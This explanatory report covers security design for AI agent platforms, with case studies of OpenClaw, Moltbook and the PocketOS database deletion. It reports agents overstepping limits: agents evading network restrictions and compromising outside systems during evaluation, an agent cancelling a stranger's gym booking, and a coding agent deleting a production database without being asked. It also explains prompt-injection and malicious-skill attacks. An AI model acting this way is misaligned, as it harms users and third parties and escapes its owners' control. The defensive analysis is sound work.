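# Architecture principles for trustworthy AI agent platforms: least privilege, isolation and credential management

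## What an agent platform is and which security principles apply

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching a mailbox, editing a file, running a command or filling in a web form, and uses each result to choose the next one. A chatbot, by contrast, only returns text. An agent platform is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, credentials and a place to run.

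An agent's model can make mistakes, and strangers can manipulate it, while it has real authority over someone's files and accounts. Engineers limit the damage mainly in three ways. Least privilege means giving a component only the permissions its current task needs. Isolation, or sandboxing, means running code inside a boundary that limits the files, processes and networks it can reach. Credential management covers the passwords, keys and tokens that prove identity or grant access, especially their scope, the set of actions and resources each one permits. Together these controls determine the agent's blast radius, the most damage it could do with the access it has. Most of the ideas date from the 1970s, but applying them to a program whose behaviour nobody wrote down in advance is newer and much harder.

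### One request, followed through

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu et al., 2026), a survey of 128 papers, divides an agent into a language model, memory, tools and the outside environment it works in. This report also names two other parts, the harness and the credentials. The harness is the program that passes text to the model and carries out the actions the model requests. The credentials are what the tools use to gain access to other services.

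*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a request that uses nearly all of these parts. A user asks the agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened, and save the summary to a text file.

The harness first assembles one long text containing the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, any relevant notes from memory, and the user's request. It sends this text to the model, which returns a structured request to call the email search tool with certain search words. So far, the model has only produced text. The harness parses the request and calls the tool, which presents an access token to the mail service. The harness then adds the search results to the long text and sends it all to the model again. In the next rounds, the model requests the full text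 of a few messages and then a file write, which the harness performs in the execution environment. That environment may be a virtual machine in a data centre or the user's laptop. The loop ends with a closing message.

Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol, to connect to tools and data from companies other than the platform's maker.

Every effect on the outside world in this example passes through the harness or a tool, so those are natural places to put a check. The agent only needed to read some mail, but if its token also permits sending and deleting mail, it holds those permissions for the whole task, whether or not the model ever uses them.

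### Why the arrangement is fragile

The emails in that example reach the model in the same stream of text as the user's request. Models follow instructions they find in content, as Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, and they cannot reliably rank instructions by source. A model that reads an email containing the sentence "forward the password reset messages to this address" may therefore forward them. Willison, a software developer, coined the term prompt injection for text in a file, web page, message or tool result that the model treats as an instruction. He distinguishes prompt injection, where the victim is usually the user, from jailbreaking, where users persuade a model to say something its vendor does not want it to say.

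He took the name from SQL injection, an old attack in which a database executes a visitor's input as a command. Prepared statements reliably prevent SQL injection by keeping the command separate from the data, but language models have no equivalent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and two security groups, reports that persistent attackers have kept getting past the separation even when developers explicitly mark off the data.

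Forbidding the model to follow anything it reads would not help either. An agent has to follow a tool's documentation to use the tool, and those instructions come from outside. Christodorescu and colleagues add the case of an agent that opens a bug report, finds that the bug depends on another one, and summarises both. Outside text changed the task, but the user would probably approve. An attack differs in who wrote the text and how far it moves the agent from its task, and software cannot easily establish either.

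The model's actions also vary between runs, because it samples its output with some randomness. A defence that depends on the model's good behaviour therefore works only some of the time. Vendors sell filters that catch 95% of attacks, which Willison calls a failing grade in web security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker with twenty attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attackers learn from their failures, so their chance of success is probably higher.

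How much harm this can cause depends on what the agent is able to do, and many agents run under their user's own login. Where no finer control exists, only the operating system limits the agent, and it treats the agent's requests for the user's files as the user's own.

### Attack, error and overeagerness

Planted text is only one way an agent can go wrong. In an outside attack, someone prepares material for the agent to find. In an honest error, the model picks the wrong filename and writes the summary over last year's accounts. An overeager agent works on the right task but takes steps that nobody authorised, such as deleting old files to make room for the summary.

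OpenAI had a serious case of agent overeagerness in 2026. During internal training and evaluation, with some of the models' safeguards switched off, agents used a shared package service to pass messages between sandboxes and bypass network restrictions. While pursuing their evaluation tasks, they compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outside attacker directed them, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*.

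The cause matters when choosing a control. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) noted in a footnote to *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, the source of much of the vocabulary below, that protection mechanisms are very useful against mistakes, but that a mistake-preventing mechanism has little value as protection if people can deliberately bypass it. An instruction telling the agent to "never delete files" can be bypassed in this way. It will probably reduce accidents, but it is weak against planted text, which arrives in the same stream and competes with it. A token without delete permission works whatever the cause. In its security guidance for companies, OpenAI likewise says that authorisation controls have to hold when agents are "mistaken or misaligned".

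### The principles

Saltzer and Schroeder proposed eight design principles for protection mechanisms. Four decades later, *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017) reproduced the page that lists them for use in a university course on computer security. Four of the eight matter most in agent platforms.

Least privilege, the best-known principle, is that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" puts limiting damage from "an accident or error" first among the reasons for it, so the principle applies even when there is no attacker. For example, an agent that summarises mail should get a token that can read mail but not send it.

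Complete mediation requires checking every access to every object. For an agent, this means checking the file writes inside a script the model has just written, as well as the ones it requests directly. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted designers to be sceptical of any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check, as an "always allow" button does.

Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses access unless a rule grants it. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator lists the websites an agent may contact and forgets one, the agent's job fails and someone soon reports it. If the administrator instead lists the forbidden sites and forgets one, everything appears to work, and people may not notice the omission until data has leaked.

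Separation of privilege means that two separate parties must authorize an action, so that no single accident or deception is enough to trigger it. For example, an agent may request the deletion of a production database, but the database is deleted only if a person confirms the request from an account the agent cannot use.

The four principles have not been equally successful. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples of security practice, while complete mediation had "failed to thrive". This is a problem for agents because they create new routes to the same resource as they run.

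A reference monitor does this mediation from outside the model, checking every requested action against a policy before the action runs. The idea comes from US Air Force work of the early 1970s, including *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). To be effective, the monitor must run on every request and resist tampering. An agent's monitor might be a gateway in front of the mail service that blocks messages to anyone outside the company.

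The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must work correctly for the security policy to hold. The glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* from NIST, the US standards institute, includes hardware, firmware and software. If the mail gateway reads its rules from a settings file, that file is part of the TCB, and an agent that can edit it can change the policy.

Ambient authority is power that a program has because of the account it runs under, rather than because someone granted it for a specific action. For example, a coding agent started from a developer's terminal can typically read the developer's cloud keys because it runs under the developer's account.

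Ambient authority leads to the confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority induces a program to misuse its own. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the original case, at the timesharing company Tymshare. A compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the file because the compiler had permission to write there. The compiler's code was correct, but the compiler held authority from two sources and had no way to specify which one it was using. An agent that follows instructions on a web page to forward private mail is in the same position, because the page's author is using the agent's access to a mailbox that the author cannot access directly.

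Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and grants permission to use it. University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, show a Unix version in which a separate launcher opens the debugging file and gives the compiler access to that one file. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an essay from a security vendor, recommends capabilities for agents. They work well for agents if the harness acts as the launcher and grants only the access the task needs. If the model holds many capabilities and chooses among them itself, planted text can still influence the choice, so the confused deputy problem remains.

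### The model as an untrusted component

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies these principles by treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats any process it runs. The trusted computing base (TCB) then consists of the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the reference monitor, but not the model. The security argument must not depend on the model resisting manipulation. Designers also have to assume that the model may attack the TCB, so every interface the model can reach must withstand hostile use.

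Under this view, a model can request something terrible without causing a security failure, as long as the monitor blocks the request. The paper concedes that training a model to resist attacks can substantially reduce the number that succeed, and that outside controls take engineering effort and make the system slower and less useful. It still argues for these controls because a rule's decisions can be explained and engineers can check the rule against a specification. Tightening a rule also never allows something it used to forbid, provided the enforcement stays correct, whereas retraining a model offers no such guarantee.

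This is a proposal for how to build agents, and existing products often differ from it. Christodorescu and colleagues, a group that includes some of the same researchers, observed earlier that in many agents the model is in practice a central part of the TCB. They compared this to building memory protection on a hardware safeguard that works only some of the time.

The evidence in the 2026 paper is a set of eleven attacks on real products. One of the paper's categories, secure information flow, means that sensitive data does not reach places the policy forbids, even after the agent has read it legitimately. Another, the human weak link, covers people who misread a prompt or misconfigure a policy.

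| Attack | Assumption that broke | Principles violated, besides information flow |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A message to summarise contains nothing but material to summarise | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin, exposed ports | A tool for sharing test pages will share only test pages | Least privilege |
| Devin, leaked secrets | The agent will use its shell and browser only for the user's task | Least privilege |
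| ChatGPT long-term memory | Only the user's own preferences enter the memory | TCB tamper resistance |
| Amp | The agent will leave its own settings file alone | TCB tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek | The model's output is harmless in a web browser | Complete mediation |
| Terminal DiLLMa | The model's output is harmless in a terminal | Complete mediation |
| ChatGPT Operator | A page on one site cannot send the agent to fetch data from another | Human weak link |
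| Cursor | Tickets from a tracking system are safe to process without confirmation | Least privilege |
| Claude Code | A simple network diagnostic needs no approval | Least privilege |
| AI ClickFix | Instructions on a web page will not end up in a terminal | Least privilege, human weak link |

Information flow failed in all eleven cases, least privilege in six, complete mediation in three, and tamper resistance of the trusted computing base (TCB) and the human link in two each. The paper's text also reports failures that its table omits, of least privilege in the ChatGPT memory case and of complete mediation and tamper resistance in the Cursor case.

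The paper proposes a plausible fix for most of the cases. For example, the agent should not be able to change Amp's settings file, and Devin's sharing tool should open only a safe range of ports. According to the paper, several of these fixes face unsolved problems, including who decides what is safe for a given task.

The counts are weaker evidence about agents in general than they seem. Ten of the eleven reports come from one researcher, Johann Rehberger, who also co-authored the earlier paper. Most of them show data leaking out after a prompt injection, so information flow was bound to score highly. The sample includes no honest errors or overeager agents. The claim that the principles could have prevented the attacks is also a judgement after the fact, since the paper does not rerun the attacks against repaired systems.

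The position stands despite these complaints because it depends on whether anyone can write the right policy for the monitor to enforce, not on how common each failure is. Even a perfect monitor will permit the wrong actions if its policy is wrong. The position also depends on whether the boundary holds against very capable models, which some critics doubt.

### Why a phone app is easier

Phones appear to have solved this already. Android's makers define a list of permissions, an app's developer selects from it, and the user sees the selection at installation. This scheme relies on each app having a fixed set of functions. An analyst can read the code and question why a torch app requests access to the address book.

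An agent has no such developer or code. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects, that the work has finished. Nobody could have written the right policy before the user made this request, because the policy must let the agent open issue 745 and write in its comment box, but do nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session.

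Next the user asks for a summary of the same issue, so the permissions should change. The platform could wipe the agent's working text and derive a new policy from the new request alone, which is safe but discards everything the agent has learned. Or it could keep the text and derive the new policy from material that includes strangers' comments. Saltzer and Schroeder anticipated a version of this problem in 1975. They wrote that static permissions were relatively easy to design, and that letting running programs request changes to them added much complexity.

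Designers must also decide where to enforce the policy. A browser agent may act through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule against clicking at certain coordinates is useless. Christodorescu and colleagues point to ceLLMate, a research system that instead checks the web requests the clicks produce, where a program can recognise an action such as "post a comment on issue 745". Policies are harder to enforce on command shells, because one command can do almost anything.

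*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues against relying on a second language model to write the policy or judge each action as the foundation for security, because that model is as unpredictable as the first and reads much of the same hostile text. The paper favors translating the user's words into a formal policy and verifying the translation. It acknowledges that nobody can yet guarantee a correct translation, partly because words like "sensitive" have no fixed meaning to verify against.

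### Two rules about which powers not to combine

People building agents today cannot wait for that research. Two rules of thumb from 2025 avoid the policy problem because they depend only on an agent's broad powers.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can steal data from an agent with all three by planting an instruction that makes the agent collect the data and send it out. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated the attack. The vendors promptly fixed nearly all of them, usually through egress control, which restricts the outside destinations and services a system may send data to.

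He worries about users who assemble their own set of tools, because no vendor can close the security gaps for them. MCP makes it easy to combine tools, and sometimes a single tool is enough to create the risk. GitHub's official MCP server could read public issues that anyone can file, read private code repositories, and publish changes where outsiders could see them. The email agent from earlier in this section poses the same risk if its token permits sending, since a mailbox holds private data and accepts messages from strangers.

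Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Until somebody can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it holds, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should not run unsupervised. A person or another reliable check must approve its actions. Meta shows the options with an imaginary email assistant. Without A, it reads mail only from trusted senders. Without B, it runs in a test environment with nothing worth stealing. Without C, it can send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has read the draft. An agent may also change configuration during a session. For instance, it could browse the web first, then permanently lose outside communication before it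 opens internal systems.

Meta's rule goes further than Willison's in its third property. "Change state" includes deleting a file or making a payment, so the rule also addresses sabotage, which the trifecta does not cover. In the terms of Kim and colleagues' survey, both rules limit how flexible an agent can be in its inputs, access and actions at the same time. The survey finds that more flexibility generally gives attackers more opportunities.

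A designer can easily check a proposed agent against both rules on paper, but the rules address little besides prompt injection. One of Meta's own examples, a coding agent that can access and change production systems, satisfies the Rule of Two because filters keep out text from untrusted authors. Such an agent could still delete a production database by mistake. Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the dangers the rule does not cover, and presents it as a supplement to least privilege.

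## OpenClaw and Moltbook: broad access and weak defaults

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that runs on its owner's computer and takes requests through messaging apps such as Signal, Telegram and Discord. Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. After several name changes, it became OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. By early March it had 247,000 stars on GitHub, where developers use stars to bookmark projects they like. The count was 363,000 in April, according to United Nations University's *Multi-User OpenClaw*, and about 388,000 in late August, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. Stars measure interest, not installations, but no project on GitHub has grown faster.

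The researchers in the previous section would give an agent narrow authority and adjust it for each task, whereas OpenClaw's makers started with wide authority and have been adding controls since, mostly in public. Their record shows which controls proved necessary and which ones users complained about.

### An assistant with its owner's authority

OpenClaw's central component is a background program called the gateway, which acts as its harness. It receives messages from the chat apps, checks who sent them and keeps a history of each conversation. The model usually runs on another company's servers, and it can request actions such as reading files, running shell commands and messaging other people. freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, also lists opening web pages and filling in forms. The agent can also work on a schedule while its owner sleeps.

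Owners extend the agent with skills and plugins. A skill is a folder containing a file of instructions that explain how to do a task and which tools to call. A plugin is code that adds functions to OpenClaw itself. Strangers write many of these and publish them on ClawHub, the project's public registry.

The maintainers gave an everyday example on the OpenClaw blog. Your brother texts to ask which iPad you bought for your dad. You tell the agent to find out and answer him, so it searches your email for the receipt and sends him a message. This task involves all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, so Meta's Rule of Two would require a person to approve the agent's actions, but the product is attractive because nobody has to approve them.

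Under OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, each gateway serves one person, or one team whose members trust each other, and everyone who can message the agent shares its authority. The maintainers advise owners to decide first who can talk to the agent and then where it can act. Owners should then assume that strangers can manipulate the model, and limit the damage this could cause. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* starts from the same assumption. However, OpenClaw's default settings do much more to restrict who can talk to the agent than what it can do.

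### Who can reach the gateway

Anyone who gets control of a gateway can run commands on its owner's computer. If the owner makes the gateway reachable from the internet, perhaps to use it while travelling, a password or token may be the only protection against strangers. If the owner forgets to set one, anyone who can reach the gateway can take control of it.

The current version of OpenClaw follows the principle of fail-safe defaults fairly well. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, as it stood in October 2026, an ordinary installation listens only on the loopback address, which other machines cannot reach. On most chat apps, a stranger who messages the agent gets a pairing code, and the agent ignores the message. The agent takes part only in group chats that the owner has listed. A security audit command warns owners when their settings depart from these defaults and can fix some of the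 problems.

OpenClaw's container images, which package the software to run in an isolated container, are an exception because they listen on an exposed address by default. The maintainers document this and tell owners to set up authentication. Still, someone who chooses the container because it sounds safer may end up with a gateway that is easier to reach than one installed directly on a laptop.

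The loopback address also provides less protection than it appears to. In late January 2026, researchers at the security firm DepthFirst found that a malicious website could steal an owner's authentication token and take over the gateway after one click. Version 2026.1.29 fixed the flaw a few days before its public disclosure on 3 February, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*.

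The gateway treated connections from the owner's computer as coming from the owner, but a web browser on that computer also runs code from every site the owner visits. Complete mediation would require the gateway to verify who is making each connection, wherever it starts. The stolen token also gave full control of the gateway, which violated least privilege and made a single leak enough for a takeover. By design, programs on the same machine that hold the shared gateway token can still make internal requests without the device identity that remote clients must present.

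Outgoing traffic had a related problem. An agent routinely fetches web addresses supplied by people or found in text, and some may point at private services inside the owner's network. The developers at first checked each web address before fetching it, but a computer looks up the name again when it connects, and by then the name can lead to a different network address. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted this kind of reliance on an earlier check.

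The OpenClaw security roadmap describes a fix called Proxyline, a component that sends the agent's traffic through a proxy server configured by the owner. The proxy applies the rules when a connection is made, which gives owners who set one up proper egress control. The maintainers concede that some traffic can bypass it, including traffic from programs the agent starts.

### Skills written by strangers

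In early 2026, security researchers found 341 malicious skills on ClawHub. By February the number exceeded 800, or roughly a fifth of the registry, according to Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem*. The campaign, which researchers named ClawHavoc, mainly targeted the passwords and keys that OpenClaw stored on its users' computers. Cisco's researchers tested a third-party skill and found that it sent data out and injected instructions without the user's knowledge.

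Skills are an especially easy route for prompt injection because they consist of instructions that the owner has installed for the model to follow. A malicious email, by contrast, works only if the model mistakes its text for an instruction. A skill can also use whatever the agent can reach, so a skill for converting recipes can access the same files and accounts as one for managing servers. This violates least privilege. The registry also violated fail-safe defaults by distributing skills without adequate vetting.

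The maintainers responded by adding scanning to ClawHub, which now combines its own scanner, ClawScan, with the malware service VirusTotal, automated code analysis and human moderators. NVIDIA contributed a tool that looks for hidden instructions, and each skill comes with a card that describes what it does and where it came from. The installer should refuse any release that ClawHub has marked as malicious and quarantined.

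These checks make the crudest attacks harder, but they also produce many false alarms. In one month in spring 2026, the team closed more than 700 moderation issues, and around 460 of them were appeals from authors whose work the scanner had wrongly flagged. The checks also do not yet cover skills and plugins that owners get elsewhere, such as from GitHub or a friend. Most importantly, scanning does not limit what a skill can do after it passes. Willison's complaint about imperfect filters applies here too, because any malicious skill the scanner misses gets the agent's full authority.

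The developers have also written fs-safe, a shared library for plugins that keeps file operations inside a chosen folder. According to an advisory in GitLab's database, in OpenClaw versions up to 2026.2.9, someone logged in to the gateway could make it read and write transcript files outside the intended folder. The library prevents this kind of mistake in code that uses it. The maintainers point out that it is not a sandbox, and a plugin with permission to run shell commands can bypass it.

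### Keys in a file the agent can read

ClawHavoc worked as well as it did because of how OpenClaw stored credentials. According to Auth0, OpenClaw kept every key unencrypted in one file that every skill could read. This is a clear example of ambient authority. A weather skill could read the key to the owner's cloud account because both belonged to the same user on the same computer.

OpenClaw's developers have since introduced secret references. A settings file can now point to a credential instead of containing it, which helps to keep keys out of prompts, logs and transcripts. According to the OpenClaw documentation, references do not isolate one process from another, and the agent can still read any old copy of a key left in a file it has access to. The maintainers therefore tell owners to consider the switch complete only after they have removed every leftover copy and run an audit command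 that finds nothing.

OpenClaw always redacts its logs, but session transcripts can still hold keys and other secrets that a user pasted into the chat, and OpenClaw advises owners to delete old transcripts. Its *Secrets, storage, and logs* recommends encrypting the whole disk and running the gateway under its own user account if other people share the machine.

Encryption alone would not have stopped ClawHavoc. It protects the keys on a stolen laptop, but a running agent must be able to decrypt a key to use it, and a malicious skill with the agent's permissions can probably do the same. Auth0 makes a similar argument and concludes that the agent needs delegated, limited access instead of the owner's own keys. Auth0 belongs to the identity company Okta and has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells products for this purpose, but its main point is right, since a key that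 never reaches the agent's machine cannot leak from it. A later section covers systems that issue short-lived credentials or keep the keys elsewhere.

### A sandbox the owner has to switch on

OpenClaw has a sandbox. The most common version runs the agent's tools in a Docker container, which gives a program its own restricted view of files and processes. The container has no network access unless the owner grants it. Other versions run the tools on a separate machine or in OpenShell, a managed sandbox that NVIDIA helped develop.

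But the sandbox is off by default, according to OpenClaw's documentation from May 2026 and the documentation for a June release. Commands also run on the owner's machine without approval by default. The maintainers describe this as an intentional choice about user experience and not a vulnerability by itself. It still violates the principle of fail-safe defaults, because the agent may do nearly anything its owner can until someone forbids it.

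The maintainers write in their roadmap that approval prompts arrive faster than anyone can read them, so users turn them off after a few minutes, a problem called approval fatigue. The developers have tried to improve the prompts and show fewer of them. An early version of the check looked only at the outermost command, so a forbidden command could get through inside a permitted one. The check now examines common forms of nested command and highlights the programs inside them for the person deciding. For PowerShell, the Windows command language, it refuses forms it does not recognize. An optional automatic mode applies fixed rules first, then has low-risk requests reviewed without interrupting the owner, and leaves the rest to a person.

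None of these controls helps much if the agent can change its own settings. OpenClaw guarded against this with a handwritten list of settings that the model must not change, but the developers added new settings without keeping the list up to date. According to OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, a manipulated model with access to the owner's settings tool could change how the gateway ran commands, handled network traffic and forwarded credentials. The attack on the coding agent Amp in the previous section also relied on the agent's ability to change its own settings. Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, OpenClaw would have listed the settings that the model *may* change and blocked changes to all others.

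A sandbox would not solve everything. Willison (2026), in *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*, quotes an OpenClaw agent's message to its owner about an Australian gym's booking website. The agent had discovered that users could cancel each other's reservations. It successfully tried this on the first person on the waiting list, then reported that its owner had moved from fourth place to third. In another case, the student Jack Luo said his agent had created a dating profile for him and started screening matches without his explicit direction.

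Neither case involved an outside attacker, and a container that allowed the agent to use those websites would not have helped. The gym could have prevented the cancellation by checking who owned the reservation. The agent's owner would have needed a rule about particular actions, such as one allowing the agent to book classes for its owner and do nothing else on the site.

### Version 2.0 and its critics

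The OpenClaw Foundation, the non-profit that now looks after the project, released version 2.0 on 30 August 2026. It was the largest update so far, with more than 16,000 sets of changes from 933 contributors, about half of all the changes the project had ever accepted. Its main aim was to make OpenClaw easier to use. The new installer starts with what it finds on the computer, including ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions and existing keys, so a newcomer can be talking to an agent within minutes. This also gives the newcomer less time to consider which keys the agent should have.

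OpenClaw did improve security in one way by storing conversations in a database instead of loose files. The program now needs to open fewer files, so it has fewer chances to open the wrong one. However, the change makes it harder to go back to an older version. Conversations started after the upgrade do not appear in the older program, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*.

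The most visible new feature is the shared cloud session, which lets a colleague join a task or take it over with its full history. This fits badly with OpenClaw's design, which assumes one trusted user. OpenClaw's *Multi-user mode*, which dates from shortly before the release, describes session ownership labels as usability features, not security boundaries. Anyone who can operate an agent can make it do anything it is able to do. By default, an agent outside the sandbox can also read every other agent's conversations on the same gateway. Teams whose members should not see each other's files need separate agents with separate credentials, preferably on separate machines.

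Brandon Vigliarolo, who reviewed the release for The Register, criticised the shared sessions for lacking network and file-system boundaries. He also objected that OpenClaw stores secrets unencrypted on disk and does not turn on its sandbox automatically. In his view, the release made the agent available to more people without making it secure by default. The sandbox complaint is the most serious, because new users are the least likely to know that the sandbox exists.

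The maintainers still describe their defaults as conservative. That is mostly fair for the defaults that control who may talk to the agent, but not for those that let it run commands on its owner's machine without a sandbox or an approval prompt.

By early November 2026 the OpenClaw blog had announced that the security firm Trail of Bits had completed a broad audit of the software through OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, and that Tencent had added its own scanner to the checks on ClawHub. It had also announced that the foundation had introduced OpenClaw Enterprise, a platform for managing agents in sensitive environments, and that Microsoft had built a product called Autopilot on OpenClaw. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had compared OpenClaw to a virus in February. An audit can find mistakes in existing controls, but switching the sandbox on for everyone is a product decision.

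### NanoClaw makes the other choice

NanoClaw, an alternative to OpenClaw, is designed to run its agents in containers. Carl Franzen wrote in VentureBeat that NanoClaw has a smaller attack surface (fewer places where an attacker could get in) than OpenClaw 2.0 and may suit organisations that want a narrower boundary.

An OpenClaw owner can get a similar arrangement by switching on the Docker sandbox, but NanoClaw runs the agent in a container by default. Unless the owner changes that setting, an OpenClaw agent works directly on the computer, where it can read old tax returns and saved passwords. Most people leave most settings alone, so the default matters more than the available features.

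Containers make an agent less convenient, because it cannot tidy a folder that its owner has not shared with it, and each shared folder gives it access to more files. A container also does little to protect accounts. If the agent has a token for sending mail, a planted instruction can still make it send mail from inside the container.

### The case for openness

Steinberger accepts that an agent that runs tools, holds credentials and installs plugins is not safe by default. In a post on the OpenClaw blog, he argues that openness quickly made the software safer because anyone could read the code, many people reported flaws, and companies that relied on it sent engineers to help. The developers moved functions from the core program into plugins, which leaves less code in the trusted computing base. They also replaced Steinberger's solo releases with a scripted process that two people run.

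Between 10 January and 30 April 2026, the project received 1,309 security reports, about twelve a day. The maintainers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. They rejected 95 of the 109 reports that claimed a critical flaw. Steinberger blames researchers who want credit for a frightening discovery. Some of the reports he quotes are silly, such as a complaint that someone who already has the token can do harm.

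These figures depend on what the project counts as a flaw. Under its trust model, the maintainers take no action on a prompt injection unless it also bypasses a policy, a login or the sandbox. A default installation has no sandbox or approval prompt to bypass. If a planted message persuaded the agent to delete its owner's photos, the project could therefore treat a report of the incident as invalid. The definition is reasonable for sorting bugs, since no code change would make the model immune to prompt injection, but it is a poor measure of how safe an ordinary user is.

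The same difficulty affects Steinberger's reply to *Agents of Chaos*. In that February 2026 paper, twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found serious failures. Steinberger objects that the researchers gave the agents administrator rights, disabled the guardrails and used no sandbox, yet presented the results as what users get by default. He has a point about the administrator rights and the guardrails, but according to the project's own documentation, OpenClaw has no sandbox by default.

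The maintainers' better argument is that users want broad access. They told GitHub that users complained when they tightened the restrictions on which files the agent could reach. Some of the hardening removed features for people who run OpenClaw alone on one computer, although it mostly addressed threats that arise when several people share an agent. The maintainers also argue that people may install what they like on their own machines. An agent without access to its owner's files would be safer, but many owners would probably replace it or turn off the protection.

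Openness has also brought security problems. Some contributors submitted other people's changes as their own to earn badges, which the project awarded for accepted work and the maintainers treated as a sign of trust. Such a badge would have been useful to someone trying to slip harmful code into OpenClaw.

In March 2026 the Chinese government moved to restrict state agencies, state-owned companies and banks from running OpenClaw on office computers, citing the danger of leaks and unauthorised deletion of data. Such restrictions do not fix the software, but they limit the damage it can do, because an agent that is not on a bank's computer cannot read the bank's files. However, local governments in several Chinese technology centres announced support for businesses built around OpenClaw, and Tencent, which sells services based on it, has assigned full-time maintainers to the project.

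### Moltbook: one database, many agents

Moltbook, an internet forum where AI agents post and humans may only read, opened on 28 January 2026. Most of the agents on it ran on OpenClaw. Moltbook's founder, Matt Schlicht, said he had written none of its code. He described what he wanted and an AI system built it, a practice developers call vibe coding.

Three days later, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz looked at the site as ordinary visitors. Within minutes they found a key to its database in the code that every visitor's browser downloads. Moltbook used Supabase, a service that hosts databases and lets web pages query them directly. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that Supabase intends this key to be public, so exposing it was not in itself a mistake. The key only identifies the database. Row-level security protects the data through rules in the database about which rows each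 visitor may read or change.

Moltbook had no such rules, so the public key worked like an administrator's. Anyone on the internet could read and alter the site's data without logging in. This violated complete mediation, because nothing checked the requests, and fail-safe defaults, because everyone had access when no rule existed.

The database held about 4.75 million records, including login tokens for 1.5 million agents, about 35,000 email addresses, and 4,060 private conversations between agents. (Wiz's total for the email addresses does not match its breakdown, which lists more than 17,000 owners and 29,631 additional people who had signed up for a future product.) In some of the conversations, agents had shared keys for OpenAI and other services in plain text.

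Moltbook fixed the problem in just under three hours, but needed several attempts because each fix covered only the tables that someone had thought of. Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January. Moltbook closed the tables of agents and owners at 23:29 and the private messages at 00:13. Wiz then found that outsiders could still edit any post, and Moltbook blocked this at 00:44. Six minutes later, Wiz found more open tables, including the sign-up list, and Moltbook had closed everything by 01:00. Moltbook also reset every agent's token. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the flaw independently.

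An error at Moltbook endangered people who had no part in running the site. With the stolen tokens, an outsider could post and send messages as any agent on the site, and so exploit the reputation of a popular one. The tokens did not by themselves give access to the owner's computer. The leaked third-party keys could be used on other services, and no change Moltbook made to its own database could prevent that.

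The ability to edit posts was the most dangerous of the three. Agents read Moltbook about every half hour, according to Schlicht. An attacker who changed one popular post could have placed the same instruction in front of thousands of agents, many of them running without a sandbox on machines that held their owners' files and keys. Pairing codes, which control who can message an agent, would not have helped, because the agent fetched the text itself. Wiz does not report that anyone carried out such an attack.

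The figure of 1.5 million agents, which Fortune (2026) and other outlets repeated, overstates how many people were at risk. Wiz found about 17,000 human owners, with an average of 88 agents each. Anyone could register agents in bulk, and the site had no way to distinguish an agent from a person running a script. The number of real agents with access to a person's computer is unknown, but it was probably much closer to 17,000 than to 1.5 million.

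## PocketOS: a production database deleted with an over-broad token

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the recent backups. No attacker was involved, either through planted instructions or a stolen password, so the case shows how much an agent can destroy by mistake.

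### Nine seconds on a Friday afternoon

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. PocketOS rented its servers from Railway, a cloud hosting company. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a long post on X by PocketOS founder Jer Crane from the day after the deletion.

The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test version of the system where developers try changes before release. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided, without being asked, to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage on Railway that holds a database's files. To delete it, the agent searched for a Railway token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token gave full control of everything in the company's Railway account. The agent sent a single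 request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to send it commands, and Railway deleted the volume immediately.

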